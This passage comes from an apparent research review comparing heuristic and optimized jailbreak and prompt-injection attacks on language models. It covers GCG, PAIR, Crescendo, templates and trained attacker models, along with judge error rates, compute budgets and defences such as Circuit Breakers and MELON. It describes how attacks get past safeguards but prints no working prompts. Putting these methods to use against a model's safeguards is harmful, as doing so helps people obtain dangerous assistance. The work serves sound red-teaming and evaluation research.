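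If r is the chance that the model does not refuse and q is the chance that a compliant answer is harmful, then the chance p that an attempt succeeds is r × q. GCG mostly raises r. Suppose it raises r from 2% to 50% while q stays at 20%, so that p goes from 0.4% to 10%. The attacker then needs seven answers for an even chance of success, instead of 173. But two GCG steps take as much compute as 184 answers, so an attacker who wants a single success would do better to keep sampling the original request. The optimized prompt is worth computing when calls to the target are limited or when the attacker can reuse it. Even if the model never refused, p could not rise above 20%, so the attacker would usually still need several answers.

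### Where more tries are not enough

The same study also contains evidence in favor of optimization. Beyer and colleagues tried GCG with a different objective, which makes the first token of the answer as unpredictable as possible. This spreads the answers out so that more of them start with something other than a refusal, without targeting any particular response. The table gives success rates in percent, with 250 steps for each GCG attack. The ranges for plain requests cover two temperatures.

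| Target | 1,000 answers to the plain request | GCG, 1 answer | GCG, 50 answers | GCG with the new objective, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 45–51 | 20 | 87 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61–71 | 37 | 79 | 84 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 9–13 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 9 | 4 | 52 | 55 |

Plain sampling with 50 answers beat GCG with its usual single answer on all four models, using less than a twentieth of the computation. With 50 answers, GCG beat plain sampling on three of the four models. The number of answers also changes which model looks safer. Gemma 3 resists GCG better than Llama 3.1 when the attacker samples one answer, but worse when the attacker samples 50.

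For Llama 3.1, Beyer and colleagues also report that plain sampling succeeded on 46% of requests after 50 answers and 65% after 1,000, well short of the 84% that the new objective reached. However, 1,000 answers take much less computation than 250 steps. A power law fitted to the two sampling results (b = 0.14) would give about 78% after 23,000 answers, close to both ordinary GCG's 79% and the new objective's 84%. An estimate from two points is rough, but most of the gap on this model may come from the difference in computation.

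A little optimization can save computation if it uses the right objective. After five steps and 50 sampled answers, GCG with the new objective succeeded on 64% of requests. That took as much computation as sampling about 510 answers, roughly half of what plain sampling needed to reach 65%. Five steps of ordinary GCG with 50 answers reached 46%, the same as plain sampling with 50 answers.

The clearest case for optimization is the "deeply aligned" Llama 2, which was trained to return to refusing even after it has begun to comply. Plain sampling succeeded on 2% of requests after ten answers, 4% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. If success kept roughly doubling with every tenfold increase, 23,000 answers would succeed on only about a quarter of requests, while GCG succeeded on more than half with 50 answers. GCG with a single answer succeeded on 4%, so an attacker needs both optimization and repetition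 on this model.

On the model with Circuit Breakers, neither GCG nor repeated sampling helped much. GCG with 50 answers did no better than 1,000 answers to the plain request. Best-of-N reached a 52% success rate on the same model, but it used 10,000 altered prompts, and Hughes and colleagues counted even partly useful answers as successes. Its higher rate could therefore come from the alterations, the extra tries or the more lenient standard.

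Sampling many answers also gives the judge more chances to mark a failed answer as a success. People checked 400 answers that the judge in Beyer and colleagues' study had marked as successes. They agreed with 59% of the verdicts when the attack sampled one answer, and with 54% when the marked answer was the only success among many. Correcting for this lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 by about a fifth with one answer but only about a twentieth with 50, because most successful runs contained several marked answers. The correction treats the judge's mistakes as independent, so it is too small if the judge repeats the same mistake on the same request.

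### Search budgets in longer conversations

Some attacks spread a harmful request over a conversation. Crescendo, for example, starts with innocent questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden subject. Such attacks can retry a message, go back a few turns or start again, all of which give them more chances. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five of them with their original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then ran them with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. These are the success rates in percent:

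| Attack | GPT-5, up to 50 | GPT-5, up to 10 | Llama 3 8B, up to 50 | Llama 3 8B, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24 | 25 | 61 | 58 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71 | 65 | 93 | 89 |
| Chain of Attack | 81 | 46 | 84 | 63 |
| XTeaming | 57 | 32 | 77 | 45 |
| ActorBreaker | 35 | 15 | 52 | 25 |

The three attacks that lost the most success under a smaller budget are those that rely on going back or starting again. Chain of Attack backtracks repeatedly, XTeaming restarts with a new strategy, and ActorBreaker switches to a different "actor" to build the conversation around. On GPT-5, more than 40% of their success depended on the larger budget. The success of Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door hardly depended on it.

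Foot-in-the-Door's steady results are weak evidence of its strength, however, because each attack used its own judge. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, its success rate on GPT-5 with the small budget fell from 65% to 8%. By that standard, XTeaming was the strongest attack on GPT-5, at 25%, and Crescendo was the strongest on the other three models tested.

More attempts can also replace deliberate variety. XTeaming prepares a set of strategies and uses a new one for each run, while Crescendo has a single strategy. Zhang and colleagues gave both the same rules for revising and retrying messages, and sampled Crescendo's messages at a high temperature so that every run took a different course. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs. XTeaming's rate rose more slowly, but the two ended up with about the same rate.

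The quality of the messages still mattered. At a fixed budget, replacing Crescendo's method of writing messages with the other attacks' methods lowered its success substantially, and by more than changing the rules for revising or retrying. An attack that combined Crescendo's messages with XTeaming's rules beat both originals on 19 of 21 models under a controlled budget.

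## Fifth explanation: the match comes from easy targets and unequal budgets

According to the fifth explanation, many reported matches between heuristic and optimized attacks arise because the target is so weak that almost any attack succeeds. For example, if one attack works on 20% of tries and another on 40%, their success rates after twenty tries are 99% and 100%. A results table would show them as equals, although the second is twice as likely to succeed on each try. Other matches arise because the attacks get different budgets, or because the comparison leaves out some of the work behind the crude attack, such as writing its templates. If this explanation is right, matches should become rarer as targets get harder and comparisons count more of the resources each attack uses.

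### Swapping words to fool text classifiers

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) set out to build a better optimizer for attacks on text but came to doubt the benchmark. They attacked two versions of BERT, an early language model. One sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and the other judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. The attacks replaced words with others that a standard table of word meanings places close to them, until the classifier changed its answer.

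Greedy search tests every possible swap, makes the best one and starts again. Word-importance ranking first measures how much each word matters, then replaces the important ones. The crudest attacks go through the words in random order and try one neighbour for each. With no limits on how much the text could change, these were the results:

| Attack | Reviews: success | Queries | Words changed | Sentence pairs: success | Queries | Words changed |
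|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 100% | 1,112 | 9% | 100% | 422 | 6% |
| Word-importance ranking | 99.6% | 154 | 17% | 100% | 85 | 7% |
| Random neighbours, repeated passes | 98.7% | 16 | 38% | 99.9% | 7 | 16% |
| Farthest neighbour, one pass | 78% | 11 | 27% | 81% | 5 | 12% |
| Random neighbours, one pass | 68% | 12 | 51% | 70% | 6 | 18% |

Repeated random swaps came close to the maximum score on the test with about a tenth of the queries that word-importance ranking needed. Berger and colleagues call this attack a heuristic, but it is a very simple optimized attack by the definition used here, because it keeps a swap only if the classifier's score moves in the attacker's favor.

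The careful searches changed far fewer words, an advantage the success rate does not measure. Replacing more than a third of a review's words without checking that the meaning stays the same may change what the review says, so the classifier's new answer could have been correct in some of those cases.

Adding such checks made the test uninformative in another way. When replacements had to be very close in meaning and the same part of speech, each of the fourteen attacks succeeded on only 8% to 22% of texts. Even before the other checks, the average word in the table had only 0.72 neighbours close enough to qualify, so the attacks had almost nothing to search. On reviews, the most successful attack used 2,456 queries to reach a 22.0% success rate, while repeated random swaps used 15 to reach 17.3%. Berger and colleagues concluded that the tasks were too easy and the constraints too strict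 for research on search methods.

Their results also fit the second explanation, that mistakes are common enough for anyone to find. The classifiers' fragility is a real weakness if the systems people rely on are equally fragile; otherwise it is a flaw in the benchmark.

### Requests that need no attack

Easy requests have the same effect as easy targets. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a benchmark that had given each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request. They sent the benchmark's 160 requests unchanged to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little.

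Many of the "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear breach of OpenAI's rules. The models in the benchmark had answered between 31% and 52% of the requests on the first try with no attack, and a success rate counts every one of those answers as a success for the attack.

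Harder targets can reverse the ranking of two attacks. He et al. tested eight fixed templates that hide a request inside a programming task. Across five models, the templates succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average. PAIR reached 60.8% with up to 100 calls to the target, and TAP reached 70.3%. On three newer models, the same templates scored 33% against GPT-5, 11% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP scored 50%, 12% and 43% on those models with only 20 calls.

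The test of the newer models used different requests and a different judge. However, two open-weight models appeared in both tests, and the templates' scores on those fell by only 3.5 and 7.5 points. Most of the drop on the newer models therefore seems to come from the models themselves.

### A test with fluent text and safety instructions

The threat model of Boreiko and colleagues is stricter than most. Every target received the safety instructions written for Llama 2, and every prompt had to pass a filter for unnatural text. To build the filter, they counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. The counts give an estimate of P, the probability of a token given the one before it. A stretch of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

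(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

The filter rejects a message if any stretch scores above 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of one in a thousand and a strange pair one in ten million. A stretch with two strange pairs then scores about 13,900 and passes, while one with three scores about 51,800 and fails.

Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack to the filter so that none would fail just because it wasn't designed to get past one. GCG proposed only swaps that passed the filter. Prompt random search drew its replacements from the 100,000 most common pairs. PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from handwritten templates, discarded any prompt the filter would reject. The table gives success rates on 300 HarmBench requests for five of the ten targets.

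| Target | Prompt random search | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 95% | 60% | 55% | 17% |
| Starling 7B | 96% | 56% | 64% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 30% | 50% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 63% | 24% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Average of all ten | 82% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

Prompt random search won by a wide margin without using gradients. It could try at most 100,000 altered suffixes per request, while GCG could try 256,000, so it did not win by having more trials. But the experiment did not test prompt random search's handwritten template without a search, so it does not show how much of the 82% the template would have achieved alone.

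AutoDAN's results support the sceptical view. On Vicuna, which Boreiko and colleagues included because of its poor safety, AutoDAN came within five points of GCG, a match by the margin used earlier. On Llama 2, AutoDAN failed completely, while GCG succeeded on about a quarter of requests. The two were within five points again on Llama 3.1, but only because both nearly always failed.

### The computation needed for a 50% success rate

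Ehghaghi and colleagues counted all the computation each attack used on a request until its first success or tenth attempt. An attempt with a template takes one answer from the target and one run of the judge on the prompt and answer. PAIR also runs an attacker model to rewrite the prompt. A GCG step takes 128 runs of the target to test altered suffixes, a gradient counted as three more runs, one full answer and one judgement.

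For each attack, the table lists the average computation per request, in TFLOPs (trillions of operations), at which it reached 50% success, followed by its success rate after ten attempts.

| Target | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 20 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23 (94%) | 39 (97%) | 400 (73%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, before assistant training | 9 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 59 (100%) |
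| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | 52 (50%) | never (42%) | never (31%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 26 (90%) | 72 (79%) | 504 (54%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 21 (86%) | 31 (98%) | never (36%) |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 25 (83%) | 45 (75%) | 189 (67%) |

Templates used the least computation on every target. On the smallest Qwen model and on Tulu before assistant training, all three attacks had similar success rates, but GCG used about two and six times as much computation as the templates, respectively. On the most resistant version of Tulu, the templates had the highest success rate but still succeeded on only half the requests. That is too low for a ceiling to explain their lead, though GCG's short search might.

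The extra safety training for Qwen3 increased the resources PAIR needed but nearly doubled GCG's success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training material, which contained attacks in ordinary language but nothing like GCG's strings of tokens. A ranking of attacks therefore depends partly on which attacks the defender prepared for.

Between the half-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that use a lot of compute and poorly against those that use little. But much of the difference arises because the totals include the judge, which has eight billion parameters whatever the target. On the smallest model, the judge accounts for more than 90% of the compute in a template attempt. By the compute formulas,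 a template attempt uses only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much compute on the larger target, while a GCG step uses about five to ten times as much. After allowing for this, templates needed 2 to 2.5 times as many attempts on the larger target, and GCG needed two to four times as many steps. Size may protect better against GCG than against templates, but these ranges overlap too much to confirm this.

(Those ranges are wide because the published numbers do not quite fit together. At the stated input lengths, one call to the judge would take at least 29 TFLOPs, more than three times the whole cost reported for templates on the smallest model. The stated lengths are probably too high, since the judge sees at most 2,500 characters of prompt and answer.)

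### Why the two studies disagree

PAIR beat GCG by 97% to 73% on the larger Qwen2.5 in Ehghaghi and colleagues' test, but GCG beat PAIR by 24% to 13% on average in Boreiko and colleagues' stricter one. One obvious reason is that Ehghaghi and colleagues cut GCG's search to ten steps, while Boreiko and colleagues allowed the usual full run.

A longer search may explain why GCG overtook PAIR, but it cannot explain why both attacks did so much worse in the stricter test. GCG had two hundred times as many trials there. PAIR could send up to 60 prompts per request (20 conversations of three rounds each), compared with ten in the other study, and it used a larger model to write them. Since both attacks had bigger budgets but succeeded less often, the cause must lie in the targets, their instructions, the filter or the judge. The filter is unlikely to matter for PAIR, whose average success rate was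 13% both before and after adaptation. The two studies share no targets, and Boreiko and colleagues gave every model safety instructions, while Ehghaghi and colleagues describe nothing similar.

The studies also compare different kinds of attack. Boreiko and colleagues did not test fixed templates, so all their attacks count as optimized, and their results neither contradict nor support the finding that templates need the least compute. Nobody ran the eight templates against models with safety instructions, or compared them with a search as long as GCG's usual one on the same target.

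The judges differed in a way that probably favoured PAIR. Ehghaghi and colleagues gave the judge the prompt sent to the target, which may have little to do with the original request after PAIR has rewritten it. One of their examples begins with a request for help downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth attempt, the attacker model had turned it into a question about sharing open-source software. The target gave ordinary advice, and the judge recorded a successful attack. Templates and GCG are less prone to this error because they keep the original request in the prompt.

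### How judges distort success rates

Suppose that an attack's true success rate is α, that the judge recognises a share t of the real successes, and that it wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that when each request gets one answer, the measured rate will on average be

tα + f(1 − α)

Boreiko and colleagues checked six judges against human labels for 2,000 answers. The last column of this table applies the formula to four of the judges, for an attack with a true success rate of 30%.

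| Judge | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, the researchers' own instructions | 6% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained for HarmBench | 18% | 4% | 27% |
| Llama 3 70B, JailbreakBench instructions | 42% | 3% | 20% |
| LlamaGuard 7B | 52% | 8% | 20% |

The first and third judges are the same model with different instructions, so a 15-point gap between two papers could come entirely from the wording of those instructions. Within one paper, a judge's errors matter less if they are the same for every attack, because the ranking then stays the same, but they often differ between attacks.

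Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. The answers came from five attacks on four models. The labelers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%), even though they counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the instructions would work. Four other judges then classified a selection of these answers, half harmful and half harmless, and did only slightly better than chance.

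That test is harder than ordinary judging because it includes only answers that one judge had already labeled successful attacks, which leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. On Boreiko and colleagues' answers, which no judge had preselected, the HarmBench judge was right 92% of the time. But when most attempts end in refusal, the success rate depends on the borderline answers.

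Mistakes of this kind help attacks that rely on repetition. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, independently, then an attack that produces 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one flagged. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate, but it dropped to the lowest when they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction is too harsh when a request has several flagged answers, because only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

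Optimized attacks can also benefit from a lenient judge. A version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide its search may find prompts that elicit answers the judge wrongly scores as harmful. As the attacks in this study ran longer, people did not consistently rate the flagged answers as more harmful.

Judges can also miss real successes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of harmful answers raised the share that a judge failed to recognise by up to 24 percentage points. Templates often dictate the form of the answer, such as code or a bulleted list, so some judges may undercount their successes.

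### The labour behind a template

Neither FLOPs nor target calls measure the work of writing a template. Boreiko and colleagues point out that this omission favours AutoDAN and prompt random search in their own comparison, because both start from prewritten prompts.

The unmeasured cost of writing templates may be larger than the computing cost that researchers measure. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, ten attempts with templates or PAIR took 9 to 18 seconds per request on one graphics processor, and ten steps of GCG took 54 to 180 seconds. If the processor costs $1 an hour and a person spent ten hours writing the templates at $50 an hour, GCG costs at most five cents per request, and an attacker would need at least 10,000 requests to recover the $500 spent on writing the templates. GCG's usual search runs two hundred times as many trials. At the same speed, it could cost up to $10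 per request, and the attacker would recover the $500 after 50 requests.

Designing GCG took human work too, and papers do not count that work in the attack's budget either. Once an algorithm and a set of templates are public, the next attacker can reuse both without repeating that work. Boreiko and colleagues expect developers to patch known templates in newer models, after which someone has to write new ones, whereas an attacker can rerun the algorithm on the new model. Developers do not always patch the templates, though. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, the templates from 2023 still succeeded on 86% of requests to Qwen3 4B, a model from 2025.

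*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of part of the missing work. It assumes an attacker with a pool of candidate jailbreaks, each combining known techniques, who tests them one at a time until one works reliably across many requests. The cost is roughly the price of a query multiplied by the number of candidates tested and the number of queries per candidate. This includes the failed candidates, which a study that starts from a proven template leaves out, but not the cost of inventing the techniques. The attacker can save money by trying each candidate briefly first and testing only the promising ones thoroughly.

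The same attacks can rank differently depending on whether their budgets are measured in dollars, FLOPs, target calls or text length. *Jailbreak Foundry* plots success against the average number of tokens per query. PAIR is effective but uses many tokens, while ReNeLLM, which nests a rewritten request inside a scenario, does comparably well with far fewer.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would run both attacks against the same target, with the same standing instructions and filters, and use the same requests. The choice of requests matters. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, the computation that templates needed to reach 50% success on a single model varied about fivefold between categories of harm. The tester should leave out requests that the model already answers if they are simply repeated. The target also has to be one that the better attack breaks sometimes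 but not always.

To separate the value of a template from the value of a search, the tester could run four attacks:

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | repeat the request | optimize a suffix for the request |
| **Handwritten template** | repeat the request inside the template | optimize a suffix inside the template |

Each attack would get the same number of judged answers and the same computation, and the tester would plot success against both. If the two template attacks did equally well, the search would have added nothing at that budget. Most published comparisons are between the bottom left and top right cells, which differ in both template and search. Prompt random search is in the bottom right cell, so the fact that it beat GCG is only weak evidence about whether its search or its template made the difference.

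All four attacks would also need the same limits on what a prompt may look like, and equal effort spent on tuning and on adapting to the target's defences. The judge should be given the original request and play no part in the attack. People should check a sample of flagged answers from each attack separately, since one overall error rate can hide a judge that overcounts successes for only one attack.

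Human work is harder to equalise, but a tester can at least record the hours spent and the drafts thrown away. People usually refine a template by trying it on a model, which is a search that no budget includes. The tester should therefore either use a target on which the author never tried the template, or count the author's trials as part of the attack.

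## Whether the match survives strong defences

If models are full of faults, heuristic attacks should keep working as defences improve, because an attacker who loses one trick can pick another. If heuristic attacks matched optimized ones only because the targets were easy, stronger defences should stop templates and random changes first, while attacks that search for a weakness still find one.

Many published tests cannot show whether heuristic attacks still match optimized ones against strong defences, because they use static attacks, such as a list of last year's jailbreak prompts, that are not adapted to the defence. Both heuristic and optimized attacks can be either static or adaptive. Someone who reads how a filter works and writes a single prompt to get past it is using an adaptive heuristic attack. Running GCG with its usual settings against a new defence is an optimized attack but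 a static one, so if the defence stops it, the reason may be only that nobody adjusted the attack.

### Image defences that only looked strong

An image classifier can do well in a test merely because the attack fails to find its mistakes. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, called this obscurity. For a model θ and an attack f, they defined it as

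Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

where L is the average loss if every picture gets the worst change allowed, and L̂ is the average loss under the changes that f finds. Nobody can compute L exactly for a large network, but a stronger attack shows that it is at least as high as the loss that attack causes.

Several defences of the time made a network's gradients useless, so Uesato and colleagues used an attack that works without them. It shifts every colour value slightly up or down at random, scores the picture, then scores it again with all the shifts reversed. The difference between the two scores gives a rough estimate of the slope in that direction. The attack averages many such estimates, takes a step and repeats. One ImageNet defence tries to remove adversarial noise from pictures, and the attack lowered its accuracy from 75% to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the accuracy of the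 PixelDefend defence from 75% to under 10%. PixelDefend had looked far better than the adversarially trained network from 2017, which scored only 47% in the original evaluation but whose accuracy has fallen little since.

By 2020, researchers were testing nearly all new image defences with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and still lowered the accuracy of every one well below the published figure. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

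Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the ones in the original papers. They stayed as close as possible to plain gradient steps with a well-chosen loss, and used only well-known techniques. Finding each attack still took work, even though the result was simple. They had to read the paper and the source code, form a theory of why the defence might fail, and revise the attack when the theory was wrong. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they concluded that this kind of work could not be automated.

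### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues did much the same for language models in October 2025. They chose twelve published defences of four kinds: extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, filters that screen text, and checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand. Their success rate was above 90% against most of the twelve.

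The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with a static attack to 96% with an automated search. The rate against Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. An attacker model trained by trial and error succeeded on every request against the model with Circuit Breakers, whereas sampling 1,000 answers to the plain request worked for only about one request in ten.

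That attacker model made 160 attempts per request, in 32 sessions of five, and training adjusted its weights to favour attempts that had scored well. It was also given the part of the defence's paper that explains the method. So by 2025 a language model could do some of the reading and revising that Tramèr and colleagues had done by hand. People still had to design a separate score for each defence, and a poor score rewarded the wrong behaviour. Against one defence, the model learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which was not evidence of a weakness.

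In the search attack, a language model proposes eight new texts at each step, and the attack may query the target up to 800 times. The researchers ran it on about 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. They compared it with AgentDojo's own stock template. These are the success rates in percent for two of the models:

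| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |

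Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and treats any action that appears in both runs as a sign of an injection. PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are filters.

The template succeeded far less often than the search even with no defence in place, and some defences widened the gap in relative terms. MELON and PIGuard stopped the template completely on Gemini, but the search still succeeded in most scenarios. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

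However, these figures overstate the advantage of searching, because the template is one fixed text and the search gets up to 800 tries. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try could easily fail in all 80 scenarios, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 800 independent tries. Nobody sent the template, or random variations of it, 800 times. When the search succeeded, though, it typically took only 13 to 46 queries on Gemini and 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence.

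On a quick look, Nasr and colleagues saw no strategy in the search's results that was completely new to the literature or the internet. The search appears to have succeeded by picking a known trick that suited the scenario and adjusting the wording. Familiar tricks still worked against new defences, which gives some support to the view that models are full of faults, but a single stock version of a trick often failed.

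The search also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Against MELON on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks on text unreliable, but they tested one against only one of the twelve defences. It succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 98% for the trained attacker model. *Claudini* later introduced better gradient algorithms, so that assessment may be out of date.

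The evaluation left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Hidden instructions cannot change a plan that already exists, so in most of the chosen scenarios every attack would have failed, whether heuristic or optimized. These defences limit what the agent can do, because many tasks require it to read something before deciding on the next step.

### Whether the human attackers were cheap

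Twenty-nine scenarios appeared both in the online competition that Nasr and colleagues ran and in the tests of the search attack. The static attack succeeded in none of them, the search attack in 69%, and the competition's participants collectively in all of them.

The participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, change their text and submit it again, so their result doesn't show human guesswork beating optimization. Nasr and colleagues describe both the human and the automated attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes a text, scores it, keeps the best attempts and updates the approach. By the definitions used here, a person who works this way is carrying out an optimized attack by hand. The static attack was the heuristic one in this comparison, and it failed.

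Pooling the participants also makes people look more reliable than they were, since a scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded. Usually somewhat fewer than 500 people tried each one, so a success was likely even if each person's chance was small. Many submissions did have a low chance of success. With Spotlighting in place, 44% of submissions worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fewer than 1% on GPT-5 Mini. (The scoring rewarded short texts, so people kept submitting trimmed versions of attacks that already worked, and these rates do not show exactly how hard the first success was.)

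Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search had only one run per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. A second independent run could have raised its success rate from 69% to as much as 90%, though the real figure would probably be lower because some scenarios are much harder than others. So a skilled person and an automated search performed about equally well, and a crowd did better than either.

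Using a crowd is expensive. The competition offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, or $500 per challenge, and most of the work was unpaid. If 500 people had each spent two hours on it, their labour would have been worth another $50,000 at $50 an hour.

Anyone can reuse what they found at almost no cost, however, so an attack can be cheap to run and expensive to find. If F is the cost of finding it, n the number of requests it serves before the defender blocks it, and r the cost of using it once, then

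cost per request = F/n + r

An attack that runs a new search for every request has an n of 1, so each request takes the full search effort F. A universal jailbreak, which works for a wide range of harmful requests, may take a lot of effort to find but little per request once that effort is spread over many requests.

### Heavily guarded commercial systems

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimates F for two leading systems released six months apart. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked experts to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons and other biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the later one, the work took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The two attacks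 performed about equally well.

If the expert's time costs $100 an hour, the cost of finding a jailbreak, F, rose from about $17 to $700. An attacker who used the second jailbreak for 1,000 requests would pay 70 cents per request. If the developer blocked it after ten, each request would cost $70. Stronger defences therefore made the attack much more expensive to find, but how much that matters to an attacker depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working.

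This comparison covers only two systems, and only in biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and some recent systems could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find for requests outside biology. In data from a public competition, differences in model capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

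*AI Security Leaderboard* shows the same unevenness with static attacks. In June and July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with an experienced attacker's help. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random | Universal, out of 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
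|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Crude attacks were still enough on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An optimizer could have saved these attackers little money, at least excluding the cost of the known techniques. The expert's choices were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini, but mostly in the subjects where random combinations already did well. Expert knowledge sped up the search but did not reveal very different weaknesses.

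The zeros don't rule out universal jailbreaks. A true success rate of up to about 0.3% is compatible with no successes in 1,000 random tries. The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample is representative, as many as 300,000 combinations could be universal jailbreaks. The automatic judges also missed 24% of the real successes in a sample that people checked. If they missed that share for every jailbreak, one that worked 95% of the time would score about 73%, just short of the threshold.

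Attackers who adapt to the target have had more success against well-defended models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed one in six hours that worked on every harmful cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the two teams may have tested different defences. According to the security vendor Penligent, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6, some within hours, and OpenAI blocked those specific attacks before release.

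Automated searches can also get through strong defences. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI left such searches out of its tests because of their cost, though it considers them more effective against robust models, on which static attacks tend to stop improving. Optimized attacks therefore probably outperform cheap heuristics on these systems, but nobody has published a comparison of the two with the same target and budget.

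Developers now run such searches themselves. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost more than $700,000 at $1 an hour. This may help explain why FAR.AI found none with a much smaller set of known techniques, since OpenAI had already looked for the easy ones and could block them.

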